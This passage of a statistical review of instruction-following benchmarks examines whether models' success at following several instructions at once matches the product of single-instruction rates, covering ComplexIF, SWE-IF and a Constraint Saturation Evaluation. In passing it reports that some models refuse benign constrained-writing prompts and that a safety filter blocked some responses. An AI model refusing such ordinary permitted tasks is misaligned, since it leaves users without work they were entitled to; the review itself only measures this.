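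Their pool has 30 rules, ranging from line length limits to error handling. A language model selected five relevant rules for each problem, rejecting any that conflicted with those already chosen. Two of the researchers checked 500 selections and found no conflicts. The team had also removed most of the rules that Gemini 2.5 Flash followed more than 90% of the time, which makes the remaining rules more equal in difficulty.

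The table shows results for 1,140 practical problems, with all five rules in one prompt.

| Model | Rate with one rule | Rate with five | Forecast from the rate with one | Forecast from the rate with five | Observed joint rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Opus | 89% | 86% | 55% | 46% | 47% |
| o4-mini | 85% | 84% | 44% | 42% | 41% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 85% | 81% | 44% | 35% | 35% |
| GPT-5 | 83% | 82% | 39% | 37% | 34% |
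| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82% | 79% | 38% | 32% | 31% |
| Kimi K2 | 85% | 79% | 44% | 31% | 30% |
| o3-mini (high effort) | 81% | 72% | 34% | 19% | 28% |

Across all 31 models, the in-prompt power is off by 1.3 points on average. The error is largest for o3-mini, whose failures seem to cluster in the same responses. The isolated power is too high for every model, by six points on average.

A rule's position in the list helps explain the gap between the two forecasts. Kimi K2 follows a lone rule 85% of the time, the first of five rules 83% of the time, and the other four only 77% to 79% of the time. Since the order was random, the later rules should not be harder in themselves. A rate measured with one rule seems to hold for the first rule in a list but not for the later ones.

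The decay is also close to exponential for some models. On the practical problems, GPT-5 keeps 80% to 82% of its joint successes each time a rule is added. The pattern is less regular on 1,055 programming contest problems. Claude 4 Opus keeps 73% of its successes when a second rule is added and 90% when a fifth is added, so its decline slows. With five rules, the in-prompt power underestimates joint success for 22 of the 24 models with contest results, by up to five points. Zhong and colleagues are therefore right about practical problems, but multiplication slightly exaggerates the decline on contest problems.

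### How the instruction families rank

Three of these benchmarks have results for five instructions, so the same calculation can rank them. The figures are average errors in percentage points.

| Instructions | Power of isolated rates | Power of in-prompt rates |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-IF, practical problems | 6 | 1.3 |
| ManyIFEval, writing | 14 | 1.8 |
| SWE-IF, contest problems | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| StyleMBPP, code style | 32 | 6.5 |

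The practical code rules fit best with in-prompt rates, and the contest problems fit best with isolated rates, because models follow a rule in the contest problems about as often alongside other rules as alone. StyleMBPP fits worst by a wide margin in both columns. Small differences in the table mean little because the models differ between benchmarks.

Fewer comparisons are possible for the two product versions because SWE-IF does not include a separate rate for each rule. The in-prompt product is off by four points with five writing instructions and by five points with three StyleMBPP rules, while the isolated product is off by 21 and 15 points. The isolated product is least accurate for conflicting pairs of instructions, where it can be 100 points too high.

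## Tasks that are hard for every instruction: joint compliance above the product

On most of the writing and code tests, the power rule either matched the joint rate or overestimated it. On ComplexIF, Xu and colleagues' benchmark of multi-turn conversations, it underestimated the joint rate for all 14 models. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 followed 42.3% of the instructions in tasks with three instructions. The power rule predicts that it would follow all three in 7.6% of those tasks, but it did so in 15.3%.

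### Format instructions spread over a conversation

The main part of ComplexIF has 1,245 tasks with one to three format instructions each. Each task is a conversation with four to ten user messages. The first instruction comes in the opening message and any others come later. The assistant's earlier replies are fixed, and the tested model writes only the last one. Programs check whether that reply satisfies every instruction in the conversation.

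In one task, the user first asks for a poem in which an unquoted explanation follows every quoted phrase. Two messages later, the user adds that the last word of each sentence must become the first word of the next. In the final message, the user asks only for a more elegant revision. Opus 4.6 followed the first rule but ended one sentence with "sea" and began the next with "Sea-light", so it failed the task. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro followed both rules.

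The instructions come from IFBench, a 2025 benchmark that added 58 instruction types to IFEval's 25. The 14 models follow only 37.5% of the instructions on average, and the strongest model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passes 48.4% of the tasks.

When success rates are low, the joint rate can rise much further above the product than it can fall below it, which makes comparing the two a lopsided test of independence. If a model follows each of three instructions 37.5% of the time, the product is about 5%. The joint rate could be as high as 37.5% if the failures all fall in the same responses, or as low as zero if they are spread so that every response has at least one.

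### How far the joint rate exceeds the prediction

Xu and colleagues report that the models follow all the instructions more often than the power rule predicts, by 3.0 ± 0.9 percentage points with two instructions and 6.0 ± 2.3 points with three. Their published pass rates are enough to repeat the calculation with isolated and in-prompt rates. In the table, the number after each ± sign is the standard deviation across models.

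| Basis of the prediction | Surplus with two instructions | Surplus with three |
|---|---|---|
| Published by Xu and colleagues | 3.0 ± 0.9 | 6.0 ± 2.3 |
| In-prompt rates | 3.4 ± 1.1 | 6.3 ± 2.2 |
| Isolated rates | 8.2 ± 1.9 | 7.5 ± 2.6 |

With three instructions, as with two, using in-prompt rates gives a surplus closer to the published one than using isolated rates does. The choice between them matters less with three instructions because the average in-prompt rate is 37.6%, compared with 40.1% for two, and so is closer to the isolated average of 33.4%.

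The next table shows several models' results with three instructions.

| Model | Rate alone | Rate with three | Forecast from the rate alone | Forecast from the rate with three | Observed joint rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.3% | 60.5% | 20.9% | 22.1% | 31.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 44.3% | 49.0% | 8.7% | 11.8% | 22.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.7% | 42.3% | 6.7% | 7.6% | 15.3% |
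| Gemma 4 31B | 38.6% | 37.4% | 5.8% | 5.2% | 12.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.5% | 36.7% | 5.3% | 4.9% | 10.2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 16.4% | 26.5% | 0.4% | 1.9% | 4.2% |
| Average of all 14 | 33.4% | 37.6% | 5.0% | 6.2% | 12.5% |

The observed rate is on average twice the prediction, though the surplus looks small in percentage points. Xu and colleagues nevertheless write in the main text that the pass rate shrinks "roughly multiplicatively" as instructions are added. This is true in the loose sense that each extra instruction reduces the pass rate by a similar proportion, but the product of the per-instruction rates doesn't match the observed pass rates.

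One of their own findings shows the difference. Most of the models, strong or weak, keep about a third of their single-instruction pass rate when a task has three instructions. Under the isolated power rule, a model with single-instruction rate $q$ would keep a share of $q^3/q = q^2$, so strong models would keep far more than weak ones. Opus 4.6 would keep 17% and Qwen3 32B less than 3%, but they actually keep 38% and 26%.

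In the two-instruction tasks, Opus 4.6 follows both instructions or neither more often than independence would predict, and exactly one less often. It follows 46.9% of the instructions in these tasks. If its successes were independent, it would follow both instructions in 22% of the tasks, exactly one in 50% and neither in 28%. The published rates imply that it follows both in 28%, exactly one in 39% and neither in 34%.

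All 14 models show a surplus, but this is weaker evidence than 14 independent results would be, because every model answered the same 457 two-instruction and 215 three-instruction tasks. If those tasks happened to contain unusually well-matched instructions, joint compliance would be higher for every model.

### Empty responses

Some of the complete failures are empty responses, which Xu and colleagues count as failing every instruction in the task. Of the 17,430 responses to these tasks, 249 were empty, and 246 of those came from the proprietary models. Xu and colleagues note that some providers filter certain prompts and return nothing.

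Some analyses cover only 1,168 tasks, leaving out 77 for which at least three of the 12 Claude and open-weight models gave empty responses. The open-weight models gave at most three empty responses in total, so each of the three Claude models must have returned nothing on nearly all of the 77 tasks, or about 6% of the benchmark.

If those tasks are spread evenly across instruction counts, leaving them out lowers Opus 4.6's two-instruction surplus from 5.6 points to about 4.4. Empty responses therefore account for about a fifth of its surplus and almost none of the open-weight models' surplus. The published averages are slightly lower than the recalculated ones, probably because they come from the smaller set of tasks.

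### Shared difficulty as the explanation

Xu and colleagues attribute the surplus to shared difficulty, which concentrates failures in the hardest tasks. As evidence, they report that 421 of the 1,168 tasks (36.0%) were solved by none of the 14 models, 46 (3.9%) by all of them, and 701 by some but not all. The mean solve rate per task was 26.1%, with a standard deviation of 31.6 percentage points.

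Chance alone can't produce such a wide spread. If every task were equally hard and the models succeeded independently of one another, the standard deviation would be about 12 points and only about 1% of tasks would be failed by all 14 models.

The spread shows that some tasks are much harder than others, but it doesn't show that the instructions within a task share that difficulty. Nearly half of the tasks contain only one instruction, so they have no difficulty to share. Every model can also fail a task with two or three instructions because of just one of them. The hardest instruction in the benchmark asks for a story of 26 sentences that begin with the letters A to Z in order. It appears in 31 tasks, and the 12 Claude and open-weight models failed it in all 369 attempts. A model could fail that instruction every time and still follow the other instructions in those tasks as often as usual.

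Differences between types of instruction create a surplus only if hard types appear together more often than they would by chance. The benchmark's seven families of instruction have average success rates from 20% (rules about sentences) to 53% (rules about format). If every two-instruction task took both instructions from the same family, the surplus would equal the variance of the family averages, which is about 1.7 points, or half the surplus observed in the models. The actual pairing is surely much weaker, but types within a family also differ, so family averages understate the possible effect.

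Conversation length doesn't seem to be a source of shared difficulty. Xu and colleagues found no effect of length in conversations with four to ten user messages. The estimated change in the solve rate was 0.5 points per message, with a standard error of about the same size, and models followed instructions from the opening message as often as instructions from recent messages. Some topics may make any format rule awkward to apply, but the paper doesn't break down the results by topic.

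Shared difficulty should have a larger effect with three instructions than with two, which allows a further check. The beta-binomial model, in which the success probability varies from task to task, can be fitted to each model's surplus with two instructions and then used to predict the result with three. On average it predicts a joint rate of about 10%, compared with 6.2% from the power rule and an observed rate of 12.5%. The prediction is almost exact for Opus 4.6 (14.9% against an observed 15.3%) but far too low for Gemini 3.5 Flash (14% against an observed 22.8%).

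Shared difficulty of constant strength can therefore account for more than half of the average surplus with three instructions. Sampling error might account for the rest, since the average rate of 12.5% has a standard error of about two points with 215 tasks. But this check can't identify the cause, because the beta-binomial model would fit in the same way whatever made successes cluster.

### A filter that may favour easy combinations

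Another possible explanation is how Xu and colleagues chose the tasks. A strong model, either GPT-5.4 or Opus 4.6, played the assistant in each conversation and then had up to eight tries at the final response. They kept the task only if at least one try satisfied every instruction. This filter was meant to guarantee that each task was solvable, but it also becomes stricter as the number of instructions grows.

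Suppose the strong model follows one kind of instruction 20% of the time. A task with one such instruction has an 83% chance of passing the filter. If a task has two and their successes are independent, each try succeeds 4% of the time and the task has a 28% chance of passing. With three, the chance is 6%. Hard instructions therefore usually pass the filter on their own, but the filter removes most longer tasks that contain them unless the other instructions are easier.

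The per-instruction success rates fit this account. They rise from one instruction to two for all 14 models, by nearly seven points on average, although adding an instruction lowered or barely changed the rate on most earlier benchmarks. A second instruction is unlikely to make the first one easier to follow. More likely, the tasks with two instructions contain easier instructions.

This is an inference, because Xu and colleagues don't publish results for the discarded tasks. Other choices also changed the mix of tasks. Six instructions, such as one to answer with a single option and no explanation, leave no room for any other, so Xu and colleagues never combined them with others. After filtering, they also capped each type of instruction at 50 tasks but kept every task that contained a rare type. If the rare types are hard and passed the filter mainly in single-instruction tasks, this step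 would lower the single-instruction success rate further.

A mix of easier instructions explains the gap between the isolated and in-prompt forecasts better than it explains the surplus over the in-prompt forecast. Suppose half of the instructions in a pool have a success rate of 80% and half have a rate of 20%, successes are independent, and an instruction's success rate doesn't depend on what else is in the prompt. After the filter, the average rate is 53% in tasks with one instruction (the isolated rate) and 58% in tasks with two (the in-prompt rate). The joint rate with two instructions is 32%, which is four points above the square of the isolated rate but about one point below the square of the in-prompt rate. It falls below the in-prompt square because removing pairs of hard instructions leaves more pairs of one easy and one hard instruction than chance would give, and these mixed pairs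 lower the joint rate relative to that square.

The filter could still produce the surplus if it more often keeps instructions that work well together. Suppose every instruction has a success rate of 40%. In half of the pairs, the instructions make each other easier to follow and have a joint rate of 24%. In the other half, they interfere and have a joint rate of 8%. The average joint rate is 16%, as independence predicts. The filter keeps 89% of the helpful pairs and 49% of the interfering ones, which raises the average joint rate to 18.3% without changing the per-instruction rate. This would create a surplus of 2.3 points even though no task was harder than another for all of its instructions.

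The invented numbers show only that selection can create a surplus of roughly the right size. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* kept conflicting pairs and found that helpful and harmful combinations were about equally common, whereas ComplexIF removes many of the harmful ones before testing any model.

Opus 4.6 was one of the two filtering models, and it has the largest surplus of the 14 models with two instructions. Selection would lead us to expect this, but empty responses account for part of the surplus, and Opus 4.6 filtered only 235 of the 1,245 tasks. Those 235 tasks were also easier than the rest for nearly every model, by up to 12 points. Mixing easier and harder tasks is a form of shared difficulty, but even a 12-point difference in per-instruction rates between the two sets would add only about 0.2 points to the joint rate with two instructions.

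The surplus is therefore well supported, but its cause is uncertain. Vasileva, who also used programs to check every instruction, reports that failures were nearly independent, so not all tests on recent models show a large surplus.

### Semantic instructions

The second part of ComplexIF is one of the few sources of evidence on instructions that a program can't easily check, such as keeping a persona or writing for a certain audience. It has 1,471 tasks, each with one to 20 yes-or-no items (6.8 on average). The items are modeled on human-written ones from *AdvancedIF* (2025), an earlier instruction-following benchmark. Programs score about a fifth of the items. For the rest, the published scores are averages over three judges: Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS 120B.

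In one task, the model must act as a social media strategist named Pixel, whose knowledge of trends ends in early 2023. The user asks which hashtags are popular in June 2024. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept the playful tone, suggested hashtags and included an emoji, but it presented its advice as up to date. It passed five of the six items and failed the one that required it to admit the limits of its knowledge.

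Models follow these items 90.6% of the time on average, much more often than they follow the format instructions. The tasks are also longer, so the power rule can be tested over a wider range. The table shows each model's in-prompt rate raised to the power of the average number of items per task in its group.

| Items in the task | Tasks | Average number of items | Predicted, average of 14 models | Observed | Predicted, Opus 4.6 | Observed |
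|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–6 | 526 | 5.1 | 65% | 72% | 79% | 82% |
| 7–9 | 470 | 7.9 | 55% | 65% | 70% | 78% |
| 10–14 | 236 | 11.4 | 26% | 42% | 40% | 56% |
| 15–20 | 24 | 16.5 | 9% | 28% | 40% | 51% |

The joint rate is higher than predicted in every group, and the average gap grows from 7 to 19 percentage points. In the longest tasks, models follow every instruction about three times as often as the power rule predicts.

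That last group has only 24 tasks, so Opus 4.6's observed rate of 51% has a standard error of about 10 points, and its surplus of 11 points could be due to chance. The group with 10 to 14 items is better evidence because it has 236 tasks, and Opus 4.6's surplus there is 15 points, nearly five times the standard error.

A few bad responses can also distort the results for the longest tasks. Sonnet 4.6 followed 83.9% of the items in these tasks, which predicts a joint rate of 5.5%, but it passed 40.3% of the tasks. It missed an average of 4.5 items in each task it failed, compared with 1.8 for Opus 4.6. Two responses that failed every item would lower a model's per-instruction rate by about eight points but would remove at most two of the 24 possible joint successes.

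The filter also applies to this part of the benchmark, where Opus 4.6 did all the filtering. Opus 4.6 also wrote the user's messages and the items, and it is one of the three judges. Its pass rate ranges from 73.3% when GPT-5.5 is the judge to 82.0% when it judges itself. This isn't clear evidence that it favours itself, because it is also the most lenient judge for most of the other models. Still, its surplus is the hardest to interpret, because the tasks were selected for being solvable by Opus 4.6.

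### Judging every item in one call

In this part of ComplexIF, each judge reads the conversation and response once and gives verdicts on all the judged items together. This could make the verdicts depend on one another even if the model's actual successes were independent. A judge that rates a response well overall may pass a doubtful item, and a judge that has just found two faults may be more likely to find a third. In human raters, psychologists call this a halo effect. It would concentrate failures in the same responses and raise the joint rate above the product. This differs from GPT-4o's general leniency as a judge on ManyIFEval, which raised the scores of individual instructions.

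Some researchers avoid the risk by judging each item separately. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, test judging items together and separately. They use separate verdicts for their main results, citing halo effects as one reason.

The direct evidence for a halo in one-call judging is mixed. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compares verdicts on the same items judged alone and together. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with checklists, the judge Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict both ways for 88.7% of items, but all verdicts matched in only 36% of conversations. Other items in the call clearly affect the verdict, but they don't necessarily make the verdicts more alike, because the changes go in both directions. In one printed example, judging three qualities together raised one score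 from 3 to 4 and lowered another from 3 to 2.

The changes don't seem to cluster either. If 88.7% of verdicts stay the same and changes are independent, 36% of conversations would match completely with about 8.5 items per conversation, which is plausible for this test because it capped the number at ten. Scattered changes would tend to break up clusters of failures and bring the joint rate closer to the product.

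*Multi-Crit* (2025) offers better evidence that verdicts become more uniform when a judge gives them all in one call. Its judges compare two answers to a question about an image on several criteria, and sometimes one answer is better on one criterion and worse on another. GPT-4o's score for recognising such trade-offs on open-ended questions fell from 66.0 to 38.8 when it judged all the criteria in one call, even though the prompt told it to consider each one independently. The score also fell for the other three judges, but by only two to six points. GPT-5's score rose slightly on reasoning questions. The judges compared pairs of answers, so the results apply only indirectly to yes-or-no items about a single response.

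*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, suggests that halo may be no worse in language models than in people. The audit first found more halo in the models than in one group of human raters. The result reversed when it compared models and people on the same traits and with the same calibration, and no model showed more halo than the more susceptible of the two human raters. The models' halo was still above zero, and any halo can raise the joint rate above the product.

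Averaging over three judges may not remove the halo effect, because Rao and Callison-Burch found that judges share mistakes far more often than chance would explain. Random mistakes by a single judge would have the opposite effect, since they scatter failures across responses that would otherwise pass. The ComplexIF judges disagree with one another on 5% to 7% of items, so there may be a fair number of such mistakes.

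The surplus is small enough to arise without a halo effect. In the tasks with 10 to 14 items, a correlation of about 0.1 between items is enough to raise the joint rate for Opus 4.6 from the predicted 40% to the observed 56%. With two format instructions, which programs check, the surplus implies an average correlation of about 0.15 across the 14 models. The judged items are thus no more strongly correlated than those checked without a judge, although judging all the items in one call may have contributed to their correlation. Measuring that contribution would require judging the same responses again one item at a time.

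## Weak pairwise correlation and the pooled joint rate: the Constraint Saturation Evaluation

To test independence, Vasileva measured how often 601 pairs of instructions failed together. The average correlation was only 0.067, and she concluded that the chance of following every instruction is approximately the product of the separate rates. But her joint rates are much higher than the product. With eight instructions, her 15 models followed each one 40.7% of the time on average. The eighth power of that rate is 0.08%, but the models followed all eight in 5.7% of their responses, about 75 times as often.

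### Thirty-six types of instruction, up to twelve at once

In her benchmark, the Constraint Saturation Evaluation (CSE), a model must write a text on a given topic while following one to twelve instructions. In a sample prompt, the text must be an essay about renewable energy that has three paragraphs, avoids the letter e, uses no word longer than eight letters and includes "solar", "carbon" and "wind". Many of the 36 instruction types are harder than these, such as writing an exact number of characters or correctly stating the text's word count within the text.

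Programs check every instruction. The August 2026 version covers 4,527 prompts and 15 models from eight families, with 369,753 checks in total. Of these checks, 55,645 come from 444 prompts that Vasileva made impossible to follow in full to find out which instruction a model would drop. The rates in this section exclude those prompts.

For the other prompts, a compatibility checker rejects sets of instructions that no response could satisfy. It always blocks nine pairs, such as including digits and avoiding digits. It also rejects conflicting numbers, such as six sentences of at least ten words each in a text of exactly 50 words. The checker rejects about 32% of random sets of four instructions and 98% of sets of twelve, so the longest prompts come from a small and unusual part of the pool.

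That could make long prompts harder or easier for reasons other than their length. Vasileva therefore compared the average isolated rate of the instruction types across prompt lengths and found no significant difference. She also divided the prompts at each length into thirds by difficulty. With one instruction, the easy third had a joint rate of 94% and the hard third 44%, but both fell to about 1.5% at nine to twelve instructions. The order of the instructions was random, and their position had almost no effect.

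A further check used an item response model, a statistical method that estimates each language model's ability and each prompt's difficulty together. It ranked the language models exactly as their joint rates did. This is weak support, because this type of item response model ranks everyone taking the same test by the number of items passed.

These checks make it unlikely that long prompts fail because they contain harder types of instruction. But they control only the average difficulty at each length, so sets of the same length can still differ in difficulty. If some sets are easy throughout and others hard throughout, the pooled joint rate will exceed the value given by the power rule.

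### The phi coefficient

The phi coefficient is the ordinary correlation applied to pass-or-fail results. It is calculated from four counts, which the example below shows for 1,000 invented responses to prompts that contain instructions A and B.

| | Follows B | Breaks B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows A | 176 | 224 | 400 |
| Breaks A | 224 | 376 | 600 |
| Total | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

If $a$ and $b$ are the counts in the first row and $c$ and $d$ those in the second, then

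$$\varphi = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}} = \frac{176 \times 376 - 224 \times 224}{400 \times 600} \approx 0.067$$

If the two instructions were independent, 160 responses would follow both and phi would be zero. Here 176 follow both, so phi is 0.067 and the joint rate is 17.6% instead of 16%. Phi would be 1 if every response either followed both or broke both.

For each pair, Vasileva calculated phi separately for each model and took the median across the models. She also held the number of instructions constant. Otherwise, any two instructions would seem correlated simply because both fail more often in long prompts. The mean of 0.067 is the average of these medians, and 322 of the 601 pairs (54%) are within 0.05 of zero.

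Her estimates come from prompts with at least four instructions, since a given pair of instructions rarely appears in shorter ones. Even with eight instructions, each pair appears in only about 4% of prompts, so the estimate for any one pair is imprecise. The average over 601 pairs is more reliable.

A phi near zero can also understate the dependence between instructions of very different difficulty. If two instructions have rates $p$ and $q$, with $p$ the lower, phi cannot exceed

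$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-q)}{q(1-p)}}$$

Over all prompt lengths, the models avoid a forbidden word 90% of the time and report their own word count correctly 13% of the time. With those rates, the highest possible phi is 0.13. A phi of 0.067 would be about half that maximum, even though it looks weak on a scale that ends at 1.

### A match at eight and twelve instructions

The pooled results do fit a simple prediction, the success rate on a lone instruction raised to the power of the number of instructions. The models follow a lone instruction 70.7% of the time, so the prediction is 6.2% for eight instructions and 1.6% for twelve. The observed rates are 5.7% and 1.4%.

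The isolated power rule assumes that each instruction's success rate stays the same as more instructions are added, but on CSE the average rate falls from 70.7% for an instruction given alone to 40.7% with eight instructions and 29.2% with twelve. At eight instructions, accounting for this decline lowers the predicted joint rate from 6.2% to 0.08%, a factor of about 80. Positive dependence in the pooled data raises the joint rate by a factor of about 75. The rule ignores both effects, and the two errors nearly cancel.

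A cancellation at one length usually breaks down at another, but this one lasts. Vasileva fits the joint rate for $k$ instructions with the curve

$$e^{-0.376k} + 0.003$$

Apart from the small constant, each added instruction reduces the joint rate to 69% of its previous value. This is close to the success rate for a single instruction given alone, so raising that success rate to the power of the number of instructions gives values close to the curve.

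She argues that the joint rate should decline exponentially in this way if failures are largely uncorrelated. That would be true if the per-instruction rate were constant, but by her formula each added instruction reduces it to 92.2% of its previous value. Under independence, the decline would therefore get steeper, as it does for Qwen2.5-72B, and the joint rate at eight instructions would be only 23% of the rate at seven. The steady exponential decline is thus evidence of positive dependence in the pooled data.

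Her formula for the per-instruction rate, fitted to prompts with one to eight instructions, predicted the averages for nine to twelve within 0.2 percentage points. She adds that the remaining correlations do not reduce this accuracy, but they couldn't have, because the average of several pass-or-fail results depends only on their separate rates. A model that failed every instruction in half of its responses and none in the other half would still have a per-instruction rate of 50%. The formula's accuracy therefore can't show whether failures are independent.

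### What a correlation of 0.067 does with eight instructions

In the two-by-two example, the correlation raised the joint rate by only a tenth. Eight instructions form 28 pairs, so its effect is much larger. The beta-binomial formula shows how large it is if every pair has the same correlation and the per-instruction rate is 40.7%. A correlation of 0.067 corresponds to $\alpha + \beta = 1/0.067 - 1 \approx 13.9$, which gives $\alpha \approx 5.67$ and $\beta \approx 8.26$. The joint rate is then

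$$\prod_{i=0}^{7}\frac{5.67+i}{13.93+i} \approx 0.5\%$$

That is about six times the 0.08% expected under independence, but less than a tenth of the observed 5.7%. The beta-binomial model would match the observed rate only with a correlation of about 0.31.

Failure patterns other than the beta-binomial can produce the same correlation. If 4.4% of responses follow all eight instructions and the rest follow each instruction independently 38% of the time, the average rate is again 40.7% and every pair again has a correlation of 0.067, but the joint rate is about 4.4%. A small group of perfect responses hardly affects the pairwise figures but can account for nearly all the joint successes. The average phi therefore cannot show how accurate the product is for eight instructions, because that accuracy depends on the pattern across all eight.

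### Strong and weak models in one average

Part of the pooled surplus comes from averaging models of very different ability. With eight instructions, GPT-5.5 follows each one 80.2% of the time and DeepSeek V4 Pro 12.1%. The power rule predicts a joint rate of 17% for GPT-5.5 and almost zero for DeepSeek, which average to about 9%. Their per-instruction rates average 46%, and the eighth power of 46% is 0.2%. The pooled joint rate can therefore be far above the power of the pooled average even if failures are independent within each model.

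Vasileva publishes each model's per-instruction rate at every length, so one can apply the power rule to each model and then average the predictions. The table compares the results. Its beta-binomial rows use a correlation of 0.067.

| Prediction of the pooled joint rate | 8 instructions | 12 instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Power of the one-instruction rate | 6.2% | 1.6% |
| Power of the average in-prompt rate | 0.08% | 0.00004% |
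| Beta-binomial, average in-prompt rate | 0.5% | 0.01% |
| Power of each model's in-prompt rate, averaged | 1.5% | 0.004% |
| Beta-binomial for each model, averaged | 2.7% | 0.06% |
| Observed | 5.7% | 1.4% |

With eight instructions, treating the models separately raises the prediction from 0.08% to 1.5%, and including the correlation raises it to 2.7%, about half of the observed rate. With twelve instructions, these two adjustments account for almost none of the observed rate.

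GPT-5.5 alone cannot explain the rest. Its joint rate was below 50% with seven instructions and was presumably no higher with eight. If so, the other 14 models must have averaged at least 2.5% for the overall average to reach 5.7%. The power rule predicts 0.4% for them, or 1.1% with the correlation included.

The independence baseline that Vasileva calculated from rates averaged over all prompt lengths supports the same conclusion, since the observed joint rate exceeds it at every length. The gap shrinks from 26.4 percentage points with one instruction to about four with eight and 1.0 with twelve. Vasileva reads this as convergence to independence, but the gap has to shrink because both rates approach zero. With twelve instructions, the observed rate of 1.4% is still roughly three to five times the baseline.

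Differences between prompts may also contribute. Three models answered each prompt five times, and a prompt counted as passed if any response followed every instruction. If the attempts were independent, the joint rate would have risen by 51 to 54 points at the length where the gain was largest. It rose by only 22 to 24, even though nearly all the responses were different texts, so models tend to fail the same prompts repeatedly. One very hard instruction could cause this, and the product would then still hold. Shared task difficulty of the kind Xu and colleagues proposed for ComplexIF could also cause it.

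### The same test for each model

The published results give the smallest number of instructions at which each model's joint rate falls below 50%, which Vasileva calls the "compositional half-life". They do not include the joint rate at every length, but the power rule can still be tested separately for each model because it predicts this threshold.

The predicted threshold is correct for 12 of the 15 models. This is weak evidence for the prediction, because all 12 thresholds are at three instructions or fewer, where the joint rate can differ only slightly from the predicted rate. Kimi K2.6, for example, follows even a single instruction less than half the time, so its threshold has to be one.

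For the other three models, the joint rate stays above 50% for longer than predicted. The table shows these models at the last length before the threshold. It also includes two models whose predicted rate was close to 50%, which makes the threshold more informative for them.

| Model | Instructions | In-prompt rate | Predicted joint rate | Observed joint rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6 | 85.8% | 40% | at least 50% |
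| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5 | 80.2% | 33% | at least 50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 | 71.7% | 37% | at least 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 77.1% | 46% | below 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 | 68.8% | 47% | below 50% |

The surplus is at least 10 points for GPT-5.5, 17 for Opus 4.7 and 13 for Gemini. In the beta-binomial model, surpluses this large would require correlations of at least 0.12, 0.26 and 0.33, respectively. The surplus is at most about four points for Opus 4.6 and three for Sonnet 4.5. The power rule may be nearly right for some models on short prompts, but its estimate is clearly too low for the two strongest models in the study.

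The overall averages are not reliable evidence of dependence, because the per-instruction rate counts instructions while the joint rate counts responses, which gives long prompts more weight in the per-instruction rate. DeepSeek V4 Pro has an overall rate of 22.4% on both measures, but this does not establish that each response follows either everything or nothing. Suppose that a model follows the instruction in 80 of 100 one-instruction prompts. In another 100 prompts with nine instructions each, it follows 12% of the instructions and never all nine. Its overall joint rate is 80 out of 200, or 40%, while its overall per-instruction rate is 188 out of 1,000, or 19%. The joint rate is about twice as high, although the model's behaviour on the long prompts is never close to all-or-nothing.

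The same weighting affects Vasileva's comparison of models by the gap between these averages, which ranges from zero for DeepSeek to 34 points for Llama 3.1 405B. She attributes the differences between models partly to how strongly each model's failures are correlated, but some of the differences must come from how quickly each model declines as instructions are added. A model that does well on one instruction and very badly on eight will have a small gap whatever its correlations.

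### Responses that fail as a whole

Some of the dependence comes from missing answer tags. Vasileva asked models to put the final text between these tags so that the programs would ignore any reasoning before it. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in only 47% of its responses, Kimi K2.6 in 67%, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 73%, and the other 12 models in at least 90%. If the tags are missing, the programs check the whole response. The reasoning can then make the response fail the word-count, sentence-count and banned-letter checks together, even if the final text follows every instruction.

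A modest share of such responses is enough to explain Gemini's surplus. If 14% of its responses to three instructions failed all three, and the rest followed each instruction independently 83.5% of the time, the per-instruction rate would be 71.7%, which matches its published rate. The joint rate would be 50%, the lowest consistent with its threshold.

Missing tags are a less likely explanation for GPT-5.5, but refusals may contribute. The model refuses 17% of the possible prompts it fails, or about 6% of all possible prompts. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refuse about half of the prompts they fail, or roughly 40% of all prompts. A short refusal may satisfy an instruction to avoid a certain word or digits, but it will break most instructions about structure. At six instructions, GPT-5.5 would have a joint rate of 50% if just over 4% of its responses failed every instruction and failures in the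 rest were independent.

The limit on output length probably has a similar effect. Most models had a limit of 4,096 tokens, including their reasoning, so a model that reasoned too long would run out before finishing its answer. When DeepSeek had a higher limit in a later experiment, its joint rate stayed above 50% up to four instructions instead of two. Opus 4.7 rose from tenth place to second when its limit increased from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens, and the published results use the higher limit for that model.

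How a study treats unusable responses therefore changes how much dependence it finds. For Opus 4.7, Vasileva left out 340 responses that Anthropic's safety filter blocked and 57 other errors, about 9% of the prompts. Xu and colleagues counted empty responses as failures of every instruction, which increased the surplus on ComplexIF.

Taking the median across models also hides some of these causes. Six of the 15 models often omitted the tags or often refused. If phi for some pair of instructions were very high for all six and close to zero for the other nine, the median would still be close to zero. The median describes a typical model well, but the joint successes that need explaining come mainly from the strongest models.

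### One wrong sentence count

The highest correlations are between instructions that depend on the same feature of the text. Phi is 0.517 for including a table and including a bullet list, and 0.490 for two instructions about the numbers in the text. It is 0.501 for writing an exact number of sentences and making the first letters of the sentences spell a word. If the word is "DREAM" and the model writes six sentences, that one mistake breaks both instructions.

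Vasileva sorted the instructions into seven groups by the feature they depend on. The mean absolute phi was 0.113 within groups and 0.058 between them. Her original categories, such as lexical and structural, predicted the correlations much less well. The largest of the seven groups concerns sentences and contains 14 of the 36 types, so most long prompts have several instructions that depend on how the text divides into sentences.

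Errors in the verifiers can produce the same pattern. An audit found that the program that splits text into sentences also split tables, bullet lists and JSON, so one misreading could affect several instructions. Among near misses on three sentence-order instructions, at least a third of the recorded failures were wrong. Vasileva corrected this fault and rescored the responses, but she left some errors in the program that reads numbered lists.

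She concludes that these correlations are mechanical and average out over the pool of instructions. Her claim that they are mechanical is convincing, and it means that two instructions can fail together without one interfering with the other. But her claim that they average out is unconvincing, because the average over all pairs is still positive, at 0.067. Only one pair has a phi below −0.05, so almost nothing cancels the positive values.

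### Which pairs would help a developer

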